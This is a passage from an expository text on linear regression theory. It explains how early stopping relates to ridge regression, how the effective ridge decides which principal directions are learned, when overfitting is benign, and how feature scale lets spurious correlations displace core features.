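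The delay can also cause errors when the labels have no noise. Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, simulated regressions with 20 training cases, up to 100 features and noise-free labels. The error on new cases still peaked when the number of features was close to the number of cases. They attribute the peak to the smallest nonzero variance, which is especially small near that point, so gradient descent stops before it has finished fitting that direction. Their bound on the error contains the term (1 − ηs)^(2t), where s is that smallest variance. With noisy labels, the bound gains a term proportional to 1/s², so a small s raises the bound even if gradient descent has finished fitting that direction.

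People often shrink the step size during training, which can prevent the model from ever fully fitting low-variance directions. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, give an exact formula for any schedule of step sizes. The fraction of a direction left unfitted is the product of 1 − ηs over all the steps, where η is the step size at each step and s is the direction's variance. Suppose the step size starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 1% at every step. The step sizes then sum to only 10, so training never fits more than about 9.5% of a direction with a variance of 0.01, however long it runs. The loss still levels off, so training can appear to have converged.

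### Stopping early is close to ridge regression

Ridge regression also neglects small-variance directions, and it does so by a similar amount. If the squared errors are averaged over the training cases and the penalty is λ‖w‖², ridge fits the fraction

s / (s + λ)

along a direction with variance s. Ali and colleagues compare this with gradient descent by setting λ to 1/(ηt), so that more training corresponds to a weaker penalty. For 50 steps of size 0.1, the matching penalty is 0.2:

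| Variance s | Fraction fitted by gradient descent | Fraction fitted by ridge with λ = 0.2 | Penalty that would match gradient descent exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 83.3% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 0.153 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.195 |

The two methods treat low-variance directions almost identically, but gradient descent fits high-variance directions nearly in full while ridge still shrinks them. No single value of λ makes the methods match exactly at every variance. However, the last column shows that early stopping is equivalent to ridge regression with a separate penalty for each direction, larger where the variance is smaller. Ali and colleagues prove this for a constant step size, and Sonthalia and colleagues extend it to almost any schedule. They also show that a single step of gradient descent can reproduce ordinary ridge exactly if each direction has its own step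 size, 1/(s + λ). They offer this as a comparison, not as a way to train models.

Ali and colleagues also proved that, at any stage of training, the expected squared error in gradient descent's weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/(ηt). They assume that the labels come from a linear model plus noise of constant variance, and that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, but they assume nothing about the features. In each direction, gradient descent leaves less of the signal unfitted than ridge does, so the part of its error that comes from unfitted signal is smaller. It also fits more of the noise, but at most 1.2985 times as much as ridge, so the part of its squared error that comes from noise is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times as large.

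The bound also applies to predictions on the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues could prove it only on average over true weights that favour no direction. Under the same assumption, early stopping with the best stopping time has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge with the best penalty. In a simulation with 500 cases and 1,000 features, the ratio at the best settings was 1.0036.

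That assumption, though, rules out the cases most relevant to ignored features, where the true signal sits mainly in the large-variance directions or mainly in the small-variance ones. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, though they needed some assumptions about how the features are distributed. They proved that gradient descent with a suitable stopping time always keeps the error on new inputs within a constant factor of ridge's, although the constant may be larger than 1.69. They also found problems where ridge does much worse than gradient descent even with the best possible penalty, and where the gap widens as a power of the sample size. One reason, shown in the top row of the table, is that ridge shrinks the large-variance directions more than gradient descent does, which adds error when the signal is concentrated there.

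Early stopping isn't better in every respect, however. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reports that gradient descent with the best explicit ridge penalty can come close to the lowest achievable error, while early stopping without a penalty can't. The results are compatible because Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors, such as a 20% difference in error. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the comparison beyond ridge by relating mirror descent, a wider family of algorithms, to other penalties. Its inequalities are more general but less precise.

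If a small feature has no copy, training for longer or lowering the penalty can make the model use it more, but also makes the weights noisier. Neither change helps when the feature has a larger copy, because the model still divides its use between the copies in the same proportions.

### The same functions with opposite scales

Nam and colleagues show how much scale matters using two linear models, each with ten weights, trained on the same four data points. The features of both models were sine waves with frequencies from 1 to 10. In the first model, they multiplied the wave of frequency k by k⁻⁴, so the slowest wave had the largest scale. In the second, they multiplied it by k⁴, so the fastest wave had the largest scale. Both models can produce the same curves, but with different weights.

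When trained by gradient descent with very small steps, the first model fitted the four points with a slowly varying curve, made up mostly of low frequencies, and the second fitted them with a rapidly oscillating one. With ten different waves and only four points, combinations of slow waves can take the same values at those points as combinations of fast waves. Each model used the waves that its scaling let it fit the points with using smaller weights.

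The demonstration is a single example with four points, and it doesn't show that one scaling is better than the other. Which scaling works better depends on the function behind the data, and the first model would do badly if that function oscillated quickly. *Fitting very flexible models* (2021) concludes that weighting the features is part of choosing the regularisation. It recommends choosing the weights deliberately, for example to favour low frequencies when the investigator wants a smooth fit.

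With at least ten independent data points, the two models would have to end at the same curve, because only one set of contributions from the ten waves would minimise the loss. But gradient descent would fit some waves much more slowly than others. The largest scale in each model is 10,000 times the smallest, so the largest variance is about 100 million times the smallest, and gradient descent needs roughly 100 million times as many steps to fit the wave with the smallest scale as the wave with the largest.

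## With limited data, which directions are learned, and when is losing the rest harmless?

A model mostly learns the directions whose variance is above a threshold called the effective ridge, which depends on the variances of all the directions and on n, the number of training examples. This threshold acts like a ridge penalty, although the training objective doesn't include one. Losing the small-variance directions is harmless if they contain no signal, and it can help, because label noise ends up there and hardly affects new predictions. If the signal is in those directions, the model can do worse than one that always predicts zero.

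### n examples provide n units of learnability

If true weights w* generate the labels without noise, gradient descent from zero ends at the projection of w* onto the span of the training inputs. In the 3-and-1 example, true weights of (0, 10) give the label 10, and training ends at (3, 1), so the model recovers a tenth of the second weight. True weights of (10/3, 0) give the same label and solution, so the model recovers nine tenths of the first weight. The two fractions add to 1, the number of training cases.

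*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proves that this holds in general. They take a signal with variance 1, train a model on its values at n points, and multiply the signal by the model's prediction on new cases. The average product is the signal's learnability. For a principal direction, learnability is the fraction of the true coefficient that the model recovers on average, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

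Without a penalty, the learnabilities of all the principal directions sum to n. This is because each learnability, the fraction recovered along a direction, is a diagonal entry of a projection matrix, and the diagonal of a projection onto an n-dimensional space sums to n. This conservation law holds for every training set, not just on average, as long as the n training inputs are linearly independent. With a ridge penalty, the sum is less than n.

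Rescaling the features can therefore move learnability from one direction to another but can't increase the total. Simon and colleagues show that raising the variance of one direction never lowers its own learnability and never raises that of any other direction, so no choice of scales is good for every signal.

The same budget prevents some simple rules from being learned with limited data. One example is whether the number of switches turned on, out of 21, is odd or even. Kernel methods are linear models in a fixed, possibly infinite, set of features computed from the input, and many common ones treat all rotations of the input space alike. For any such method, Simon and colleagues find about a million signals (2²⁰) with learnabilities at least as high as this rule's. These signals must share n units of learnability, so with 1,000 examples the rule's learnability is below 0.1%.

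### A ridge that nobody added

The conservation law fixes the total, but not how the directions divide it. For that, Simon and colleagues derive an approximate formula. If direction i has variance sᵢ, now measured over all possible cases and not just the training sample, then

learnability of direction i = sᵢ / (sᵢ + κ)

The number κ (kappa) is the same for every direction. Without an explicit penalty, it is the positive number that makes the learnabilities add up to n:

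s₁/(s₁ + κ) + s₂/(s₂ + κ) + … = n

Ridge regression with a penalty of κ would fit the fraction s/(s + κ), which is why κ is called the effective ridge.

With 10 training cases, five directions with a variance of 10 and a hundred with a variance of 0.1, the equation gives κ ≈ 1.65. Each large direction then has a learnability of 10/11.65, or about 0.86, so the model recovers most of a signal in that direction. Each small direction has a learnability of 0.1/1.75, or about 0.057, so the model recovers only about 6% of a signal there. The learnabilities sum to 10, with 4.3 coming from the five large directions and 5.7 from the hundred small ones.

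To see where the penalty comes from, suppose we have already chosen the weights on the five large directions, and they leave some error on each training case. The small directions can fit those errors exactly, because there are more of them than cases. Their variances add up to 10, and fitting the errors with them takes a squared norm of roughly the sum of the squared errors divided by 10. The minimum-norm solution therefore chooses the large weights to minimise, roughly,

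(squared norm of the large weights) + (sum of squared errors they leave) / 10

This is ridge regression with a penalty coefficient of 10 if we sum the errors over the 10 cases, or 1 if we average them. The more total variance the small directions have, the smaller the weight norm needed to fit the labels with them, and the more the weights on the large directions shrink.

The actual κ is larger than 1 because the model doesn't fully learn the large directions either. Rearranging the equation gives

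κ = (s₁(1 − L₁) + s₂(1 − L₂) + …) / n

where Lᵢ is the learnability of direction i. So κ is the total variance that the model has not learned, divided by the number of training cases. In the example, the small directions contribute 0.94 to κ and the large ones 0.71. If there is also an explicit penalty λ on the average squared error, it is simply added to the right-hand side.

Learnability rises gradually with a direction's variance. It is 50% when the variance equals κ, 91% at ten times κ, and 9% at a tenth of κ. The learnability of a signal that mixes several directions is the average of their learnabilities, weighted by the share of the signal's variance in each. In the example, a signal with 90% of its variance in large directions has a learnability of about 78%.

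Unlike the conservation law, the formula for individual directions assumes that the training cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases. Simon and colleagues also assume that replacing the real features with independent Gaussian ones of the same variances would not change the results. They support this second assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

Earlier work reached equivalent formulas through more difficult derivations. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derived how one more random example changes the solution, treating the sample size as a continuous quantity. An extra example reduces the error by a larger percentage in directions with larger variance. The paper also derived the same result using a method from statistical physics. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model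 Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) extended the theory to noisy labels. The theory was derived for very large training sets, but it matched the average error in the paper's experiments even with a handful of examples, although errors from individual training sets of that size differed a good deal from the average.

### How more data moves the threshold

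In the example with five directions of variance 10 and a hundred of variance 0.1, κ falls quickly as the training set grows:

| Training cases | κ | Learnability of a large direction | Learnability of a small direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.52 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

When the number of examples reaches 105, the number of directions, κ reaches zero and the data determine all the weights. Five examples aren't enough to learn the five large directions fully, because the small directions take up 1.8 of the 5 units.

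Each new training example adds one unit of total learnability. Simon and colleagues show that this unit is divided among the directions in proportion to L(1 − L), where L is a direction's current learnability, so half-learned directions gain the most. With 5 examples, the five large directions together get about 40% of the next unit. With 10, they get only about 10% because they are already mostly learned, and the rest goes to the hundred small directions.

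More data helps much less when an explicit penalty or early stopping keeps κ high. With a penalty of λ = 1 on the average squared error, κ is 1.30 at 50 cases and still 1.01 at 1,000. The learnability of a small direction rises only from 0.07 to 0.09, although 105 cases would be enough to learn it completely without the penalty. Simon and colleagues call this the regularisation-limited regime. In the data-limited regime, the penalty is already so weak that κ is close to its minimum for that sample size, so weakening the penalty further or training longer doesn't help.

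They use these two regimes to explain an observation about image-recognition networks. Networks trained on different amounts of data have nearly the same test error early in training, and their errors separate only later. In kernel regression, the test errors also start close together and separate as the penalty λ falls, at about the point where 1/λ reaches the inverse of the minimum κ.

### How small directions absorb label noise

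*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear model, but only when there are many more low-variance directions than training cases.

Let T be the total variance of the small directions. When there are many of them with similar variances, the training inputs' components along these directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each has a squared length close to T. To fit an error e in one label, the solution adds about e/T times that case's small coordinates to the weights, which changes the output on that case by e. A new case is nearly perpendicular to it along the small directions, so the memorised error changes the new case's output by only about e√Q/T, where Q is the sum of the squares of the small variances.

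If the noise has variance τ², squaring this change and adding it up over n training cases gives an expected squared error of

τ² n Q/T²

The ratio T²/Q is the effective number of directions sharing the noise. It equals m for m directions of equal variance and is smaller if a few dominate. The large directions also fit some of the noise, as in ordinary regression, and k of them add about τ²k/n to the prediction error.

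Bartlett and colleagues make this precise with two kinds of effective rank. Sort the variances from largest to smallest and leave out the first k. The two ranks of what remains are

r_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)² / (s_{k+1}² + s_{k+2}² + …)

The rank r_k decides where the large directions end. The theorem sets k* to be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The error that the noise causes is then, up to constant factors,

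τ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

If k* exceeds a fixed fraction of n, the noise always does substantial harm. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the coordinates along the principal directions are independent and rarely take extreme values, but not that they are Gaussian.

In the example with 10 cases, k = 5 gives 5/10 + 10/100, so the noise adds an error of about 0.6τ². Simon and colleagues' more exact formula gives 0.67τ². Now suppose there are 1,000 training cases, and the small directions' total variance is still 10 but is spread over 100,000 directions, each with a variance of 0.0001. The added error falls to 0.005 + 0.01, or 1.5% of the noise variance. The model still reproduces every noisy label exactly, and the learnability of the large directions is 99.9%.

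The small directions need enough total variance, spread evenly enough, to absorb the noise, but too much raises κ, and the model starts to lose the signal in the large directions. Bartlett and colleagues show that only a narrow range of decay rates meets both requirements if the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances. If the kth variance is proportional to 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), for example, overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1, so that the variances shrink just fast enough for their sum to be finite.

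Benign overfitting occurs much more easily when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of training examples, n. The variances can even shrink exponentially, provided that every direction also has a small amount of extra variance. The total of this extra variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives simpler sufficient conditions for Gaussian data. Overfitting is benign if there is any way to divide the directions into large and small ones such that, as n grows, the number of large directions becomes negligible compared with n, the effective number of small directions becomes much greater than n, and ‖w*‖²T/n approaches zero, where T is the total variance of the small directions. The corresponding condition in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem uses the total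 variance of all the directions, so a few very large variances can make it fail even when overfitting is benign.

Koehler and colleagues also show that, with high probability, every exact fit with norm at most B has a squared error on new cases of at most slightly more than B² times the total variance of the features, divided by the number of training cases, n. A fit whose norm is slightly above the minimum therefore has nearly the same guarantee as the minimum-norm fit. This result is close to the kind of theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues found missing, one that ties a model's low norm to good prediction, but it covers only linear models with Gaussian features.

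The condition on ‖w*‖²T/n also requires the signal to be in high-variance directions. In the example with 1,000 cases, a signal of variance 1 in a direction of variance 10 needs a squared weight of 0.1, so ‖w*‖²T/n is 0.001. The same signal in a direction of variance 0.0001 needs a squared weight of 10,000, so ‖w*‖²T/n is 100.

### The same mechanism erases signal

The minimum-norm solution fits signal and noise in the same way, so it also disperses a signal in the small directions. Muthukumar and colleagues measure this dispersal with two quantities. Survival is the fraction of the signal's true coefficient that the model keeps. Contamination is the error that the lost part adds to predictions on new cases, because the model reproduces the training labels by assigning that part to other features.

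For exact copies, the share formula from the previous section gives survival, and contamination depends on how many copies split the rest of the weight. The contributions of many equal copies partly cancel on new cases, so they contaminate predictions less than those of a few copies would.

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, extend both quantities to random features. If the true signal is a single feature with a variance of 1, and the features are uncorrelated, then

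squared error on new cases = (1 − survival)² + contamination²

Here contamination is the standard deviation of the part of the prediction that comes from the other features. The average survival is the learnability.

In the example with 10 training cases, a signal in one of the small directions has a survival of about 0.06 and a contamination of about 0.77. The total squared error is about 1.48, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero. By Simon and colleagues' formulas, 92% of the squared contamination is in the five large directions. The model mostly misses the small feature and also gives the large features false weights, which fit labels that have nothing to do with them.

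The next table gives the expected squared error at different sample sizes. The signal again has a variance of 1, and the last column gives the error that label noise would add if it also had a variance of 1:

| Training cases | Signal in a large direction | Signal in a small direction | Added by label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.67 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
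| 20 | 0.004 | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.0003 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 100 | less than 0.0001 | 0.05 | 20 |

If the signal is in a small direction, the model does worse with 20 examples than with none. Simon and colleagues show that the first few examples raise the error for any direction whose variance is less than the sum of the squared variances divided by twice the sum of the variances. In the example this limit is about 4.2, and all the small directions have variances below it. The error rises even without label noise, and this rise is separate from the peak in error that Grosse found when there are about as many examples as features.

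The last column shows the same kind of peak. With 100 cases and 105 directions, the model has learned nearly everything, but it has hardly any spare directions to absorb the noise, so the noise is multiplied twentyfold. A ridge penalty of λ = 0.05 cuts the error added by noise from 20 to 0.4. But it raises the error for a signal in a small direction from 0.05 to 0.37, so whether the penalty helps depends on how noisy the labels are and which directions the signal lies in.

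Signal can also disappear when all the features have the same variance. Muthukumar and colleagues simulated 5,000 training cases with up to 30,000 such features, of which only 500 affected the label. With 30,000 features, each has a learnability of 5,000/30,000, so the model recovers about a sixth of each true weight. As they added more features, the error approached that of always predicting zero. The minimum-norm solution favors features with higher variance, but the 500 useful features had the same variance as the rest.

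In the 2020 paper, Muthukumar and colleagues find the point at which a signal starts to disappear in data with two levels of variance. As n grows, the model recovers a signal in the large directions if their variance is much greater than the total small variance divided by n, and loses it if their variance is much smaller. We would expect this, since the effective ridge κ is close to that ratio. All of their cases have enough small directions to absorb the noise, so the signal can be lost even when the noise is harmless. They also show that correct classification requires less than recovering the signal, because it depends only on the ratio of survival to contamination.

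Muthukumar and colleagues show in their 2019 paper that noise adds error to every exact fit, at least about τ²n/d for d features under mild conditions, even if we choose the fit knowing the true weights. Methods that look for a few important features can keep a sparse signal, but if they continue until they fit the labels exactly, they also fit the noise with only about n features and overfit it. To keep the signal and still absorb the noise, the paper proposes a two-step method that first finds the few features that carry the signal, then spreads the remaining errors thinly over all the features. Its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, but only if the signal is sparse.

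### Alignment between signal and variance

Canatar and colleagues measure how well a signal matches the data by the fraction of the signal's variance that lies in the top few directions. If one signal has a larger fraction than another in the top k directions for every k, its relative error is lower at every sample size, at least when the labels have no noise. They compared two tasks on the MNIST digits, telling 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s, using a kernel derived from a two-layer network. The variances along the directions were almost the same in both tasks, but more of the label was in the top directions for 0s and 1s, and the error fell faster with sample size.

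*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) shows that whether a signal is best placed in the direction with the most variance depends on how much larger that variance is. In their data, every direction has variance 1 except one, the spike, which has variance 1 + γ. They fix the length of the true weight vector at 1 and compare a signal entirely along the spike with one entirely outside it, as c, the number of features per training case, grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the excess error goes to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive value, and catastrophic if it grows without bound.

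With a signal along the spike and no label noise, their formula for the excess error simplifies to

(1 − 1/c) c² (1 + γ) / (c + γ)²

For 100 features per training case, this gives:

| Extra variance of the spike, γ | Excess error | Variance of the signal | Fraction of the signal's variance that the error amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 11 | 82% |
| 100 | 25 | 101 | 25% |
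| 1,000 | 8.2 | 1,001 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 10,001 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 100,001 | 0.0001% |

A signal outside the spike has an excess error of 0.99 for every γ. A signal along the spike has a larger excess error until γ reaches c(c − 2), which is 9,800 here. As c grows, overfitting is catastrophic if γ also grows but more slowly than c², and benign only if γ grows faster than c².

As the spike grows, the error can grow too, which counts as "catastrophic", even though the model recovers an ever larger fraction of the signal (last column). This happens because the weight has a fixed length, so a larger spike also makes the labels vary more. The error for a signal outside the spike counts as "tempered", but at 0.99 it is nearly all of the signal's variance of 1. The fraction recovered is therefore a better guide to which features a model uses, and it is always higher for the direction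 with more variance. The absolute error matters more when an error of a given size does the same harm however much the labels vary.

Li and Sonthalia find a more serious problem when the label depends on the spike and the background with different coefficients. They treat each input as the sum of a spike part and a background part, and the background also varies a little along the spike direction. No linear model of the inputs can match such a label exactly. Without a shift between training and test data, overfitting is then never benign in the settings they study. When the spike and the background have equal total variance, alignment helps only if the spike's coefficient is between 1/c and 2 − 1/c times the background's. Alignment can therefore be harmful when the spike affects the label much more strongly than the background does. They also observed harmful alignment in experiments with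 nonlinear models.

### Other norms and non-Gaussian data

All of these results concern the smallest Euclidean norm, but some optimisers favour other norms. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, extend benign overfitting to exact fits that minimise a p-norm, which is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the absolute weights. The Euclidean norm is the case p = 2. Their theorem covers every p greater than 1, including infinity, where the norm is the largest absolute weight. The features must be independent and rarely take extreme values, but they need not be Gaussian.

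The proof uses the same idea as the derivation of the effective ridge. When there are many small features, the norm needed to fit the leftover errors depends almost entirely on their Euclidean length, whichever p-norm we minimise. The weights on the large features are therefore almost the ones least squares would give.

For the Euclidean norm, with m small features of equal variance s and a signal that lies only in relatively few large ones, the main requirement is

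ms ≪ n ≪ m

The total variance of the small features must be much less than the number of training cases, which must be much less than the number of small features. Barzilai and Shamir note that this condition matches the necessary and sufficient conditions of Bartlett and colleagues. The example with 1,000 cases and 100,000 small features easily meets it, since the total variance of those features is 10.

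For the largest-weight norm, the requirement becomes m²s ≪ n ≪ m. In the same example, m²s is a million, so the theorem no longer guarantees that overfitting is benign. Giving many features the same small weight doesn't increase this norm any more than giving that weight to one feature, so it is much easier to fit the labels with the small features while keeping the norm low. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the model might still predict well.

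The theorem does not extend to p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and benign overfitting can fail for this norm. Koehler and colleagues proved that it occurs with some Gaussian data. But Barzilai and Shamir show that if each feature instead takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, the excess error can grow at least in proportion to τ² log n. The features can be independent and have the same variances in both cases, so that only the shape of their distribution differs.

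Replacing real features with Gaussian ones, as the formula for learnability does, is therefore not safe for every norm. The label-noise results for the Euclidean norm don't depend on this replacement, but they still assume independent coordinates. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for the features of very wide neural networks, even though these networks behave almost like linear models.

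## When does a spurious feature displace the true one, and are linear models really biased by scale?

A spurious feature can supply most of a linear model's output if it has a large variance and correlates closely with the feature that determines the label. But this happens only if the data leave the weights undetermined, a penalty shrinks the weights, or training stops early. When the data have a unique best fit and training reaches it, rescaling the features doesn't change the model's predictions. This is why researchers who asked whether linear models favour large features have reached seemingly opposite answers.

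A core feature determines the label both in training and in use. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is correlated with the label in training, but that correlation may not hold in use. In photographs of boats, the shape of the hull is a core feature and the blue water behind it is a spurious one.

### One core feature and one spurious feature

Suppose the label equals a core feature with mean zero and variance 1. A spurious feature has standard deviation v and correlation r with the core feature, so their covariance is rv. The true weights are 1 and 0. Ridge regression on unlimited data, with a penalty of κ times the sum of squared weights, gives a core weight w_c and a spurious weight w_s that satisfy

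(1 + κ) w_c + rv w_s = 1

rv w_c + (v² + κ) w_s = rv

The same equations give the approximate average weights when κ is the effective ridge that comes from having too few examples. Their solution is

w_c = (v²(1 − r²) + κ) / D and w_s = κrv / D

where D = (1 + κ)(v² + κ) − r²v². A feature's typical contribution to the output is its weight times its standard deviation, so the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution is

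κrv² / (v²(1 − r²) + κ)

For r = 0.9 and κ = 0.5:

| Standard deviation v of the spurious feature | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio of contributions | Squared error on cases like the training data | Squared error if the features become independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spurious feature | 0.67 | – | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.076 | 0.37 |
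| 3 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.83 | 0.090 | 0.80 |

The penalty shrinks the core weight, which leaves part of the label unfitted. The spurious feature can predict most of that part, and it needs only a small weight to do so if its values are large. Its weight is smaller with v = 3 than with v = 1, but it contributes more to the prediction because its values are larger. If the correlation reverses to −0.9 when the model is used, the error with v = 3 rises to 1.52, which is worse than always predicting zero.

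When κ = 0 and r is below 1, the ratio is zero for any v, because the core feature fits the label completely and leaves nothing for the spurious feature to predict. When r = 1, the ratio is v² for every positive κ, which is the sharing rule for exact copies.

Between these extremes, the spurious feature contributes more than the core feature only if rv² is greater than 1 and

κ > v²(1 − r²) / (rv² − 1)

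For r = 0.9 and v = 3, the spurious feature contributes more than the true one only when the penalty κ exceeds 0.24. If both features have the same scale, the spurious one never contributes more, however strong the penalty.

Too few training examples can produce the same result without a penalty. Suppose the model also has 5,000 irrelevant features, each with a variance of 0.01. With 100 examples, the effective ridge is about 0.5, and a spurious feature with v = 3 contributes 1.8 times as much as the core feature. The ratio falls to about 1 with 200 examples and to 0.19 with 1,000, although the correlation stays at 0.9.

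Early stopping works similarly. With unlimited data, no penalty and v = 3, the first step of gradient descent from zero gives a ratio of 8.1. With a step size of 0.1, the ratio is 3.0 after 10 steps, 0.56 after 50 and 0.03 after 200.

### Many features at once

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study the general case, where the inputs have many core coordinates and equally many spurious ones. To measure how much a model has learned from the spurious part, they imagine taking a picture of a boat on water and replacing the boat with an unrelated object while keeping the water. Their measure, C, is the covariance between the model's output on the altered picture and the label of the original. C is zero if the model doesn't use the background.

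In the two-feature example, C is r times the typical spurious contribution, or about 0.05, 0.28 and 0.52 for the three values of v. A large C guarantees errors once the correlation breaks. If the outputs and the correct answers both have mean zero and variance 1, the squared error on altered inputs is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.27 when C is 0.5.

Their main theorem gives a formula for C under ridge regression when the data are Gaussian and the number of examples is proportional to the number of features. With high probability, C is close to the value we get by replacing the trained weights with (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σw*, where Σ is the covariance matrix, w* holds the true weights and κ is the effective ridge. With one core and one spurious feature, the formula reduces to the calculation above.

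They also prove that without a penalty, C averages zero over the label noise if the data determine all the weights. Least squares then gives the true weights plus an error that comes only from the noise. This result requires at least as many examples as weights, so it doesn't cover overparameterised models, whose effective ridge is positive even without a penalty.

To show what makes a spurious feature easy to learn, Bombari and Mondelli derive upper bounds on C. One of them is proportional to

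κ (s_max − s_min) / s_min

Here s_max is the largest variance of the spurious features in any direction, or equivalently the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, and s_min is the smallest variance they have left in any direction once we know the core features. If s_min is small, the core features nearly determine some part of the spurious ones, so the correlation is strong. Bombari and Mondelli interpret a large s_max as a sign that the spurious features are simple. For example, the pixels of a plain blue background change together, so most of their variance lies in a few directions.

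An upper bound can't show that a larger s_max makes a model learn more of the spurious feature, so that claim rests on their experiments. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 800 features, C rose with s_max. But they held s_min at 0.5, so raising s_max increased both the spurious feature's variance and its correlation with the core feature. The correlation is 0.87 when s_max is 2, their default, and 0.98 when s_max is 15. By their formula, C rises from about 0.33 to 0.82 over this range. With the correlation fixed at 0.87, C would reach only 0.55, so the larger variance accounts for a little under half of the increase.

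Their experiment on real images has a similar problem. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, with the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core feature and the border as the background. Adding random noise to the border spread its variance over more directions, and C fell. But the noise also obscured the background, which weakened the correlation.

### The penalty with the lowest test error uses the spurious feature

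The table for the two-feature example shows why ordinary testing doesn't expose the problem. At all three scales, adding the spurious feature lowers the error on cases like the training data, because the feature helps make up for the shrunken core weight. Adding it raises the error only on cases where the correlation breaks.

Bombari and Mondelli prove a more general version of this trade-off. When there are more examples than weights and the labels are noisy, a small ridge penalty lowers the ordinary test loss. If the core features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the penalty also raises C. With enough examples per weight, the penalty that minimises the test loss lies in the range where C is positive and still increasing. Under these conditions, someone who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source will choose one that makes the model use the spurious feature.

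The same pattern appeared in Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones in which about 93% of the zeros were blue and 93% of the ones were red. For a linear model, C was close to zero when the penalty was very weak. Around λ = 0.1, strengthening the penalty both lowered the test loss and raised C. C peaked at around λ = 10 and then fell, because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output.

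These images have 2,352 colour values, more than the 1,000 or 2,000 training examples, so the theorem about unpenalised training doesn't explain why C was close to zero. A likely reason is that such simple images hardly vary in most directions, which keeps the effective ridge small. A linear model with more weights than examples therefore relies on a spurious feature only if the directions it could use to fit the leftover errors have enough total variance.

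### A nonlinear layer can act like a penalty

When Bombari and Mondelli trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 300 units on the coloured digits, C stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty. They explain the difference with a random-features model, which passes the inputs through a fixed layer of random weights and a nonlinear function. Training adjusts only the weights on the resulting p features, so the model is linear in those features but not in the original inputs.

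Each random feature has a part that is linear in the inputs and a nonlinear remainder. Let μ₁² and μ̃² be the sizes of these two parts, and let the data matrix X have n rows and m columns. When p is much larger than n, the dot products between the training cases' random features are approximately

p (μ₁² XXᵀ/m + μ̃² I)

The nonlinear remainders of different cases are nearly perpendicular, so they add only to the diagonal of this matrix. Ridge regression adds a constant to the diagonal too. The random-features model, trained by gradient descent from zero without a penalty, therefore makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs with

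λ = (m/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²)

The remainders play the same role as the many small directions in the previous section. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the equivalence also holds for new inputs from a different distribution, which matters because C depends on combinations of core and spurious features that don't occur in training.

In a simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the tanh function gave an equivalent penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive C. A function much closer to linear gave a penalty of about 0.005 and a C near zero. A nonlinear layer can therefore make scale matter on data where a linear model would recover the true weights.

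### Rescaling cannot change a unique best fit

Suppose we multiply one feature by a nonzero constant a in every training and test case. A linear model gives the same outputs as before if we divide that feature's weight by a. Rescaling therefore doesn't change which functions the model can represent or their training losses. If one function has a lower loss than all the others, it still does after rescaling, and each feature contributes as much to its output as before.

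This argument fails with a ridge penalty, because the penalty depends on the weights and rescaling a feature changes the weights needed to represent the same function. It fails for the same reason when several functions fit the data exactly and we choose the one whose weights have the smallest norm. It also fails with early stopping, because gradient descent learns an uncorrelated feature a² times as fast after the rescaling. The argument doesn't cover classifiers trained with the logistic loss on separable classes, because no finite weights minimize that loss.

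One can therefore test whether scale contributes to a model's reliance on a shortcut by rescaling the shortcut and training again in the same way. If the reliance changes, scale was part of the cause. If it doesn't, the best fit to the training data uses the shortcut, and changing the units won't help.

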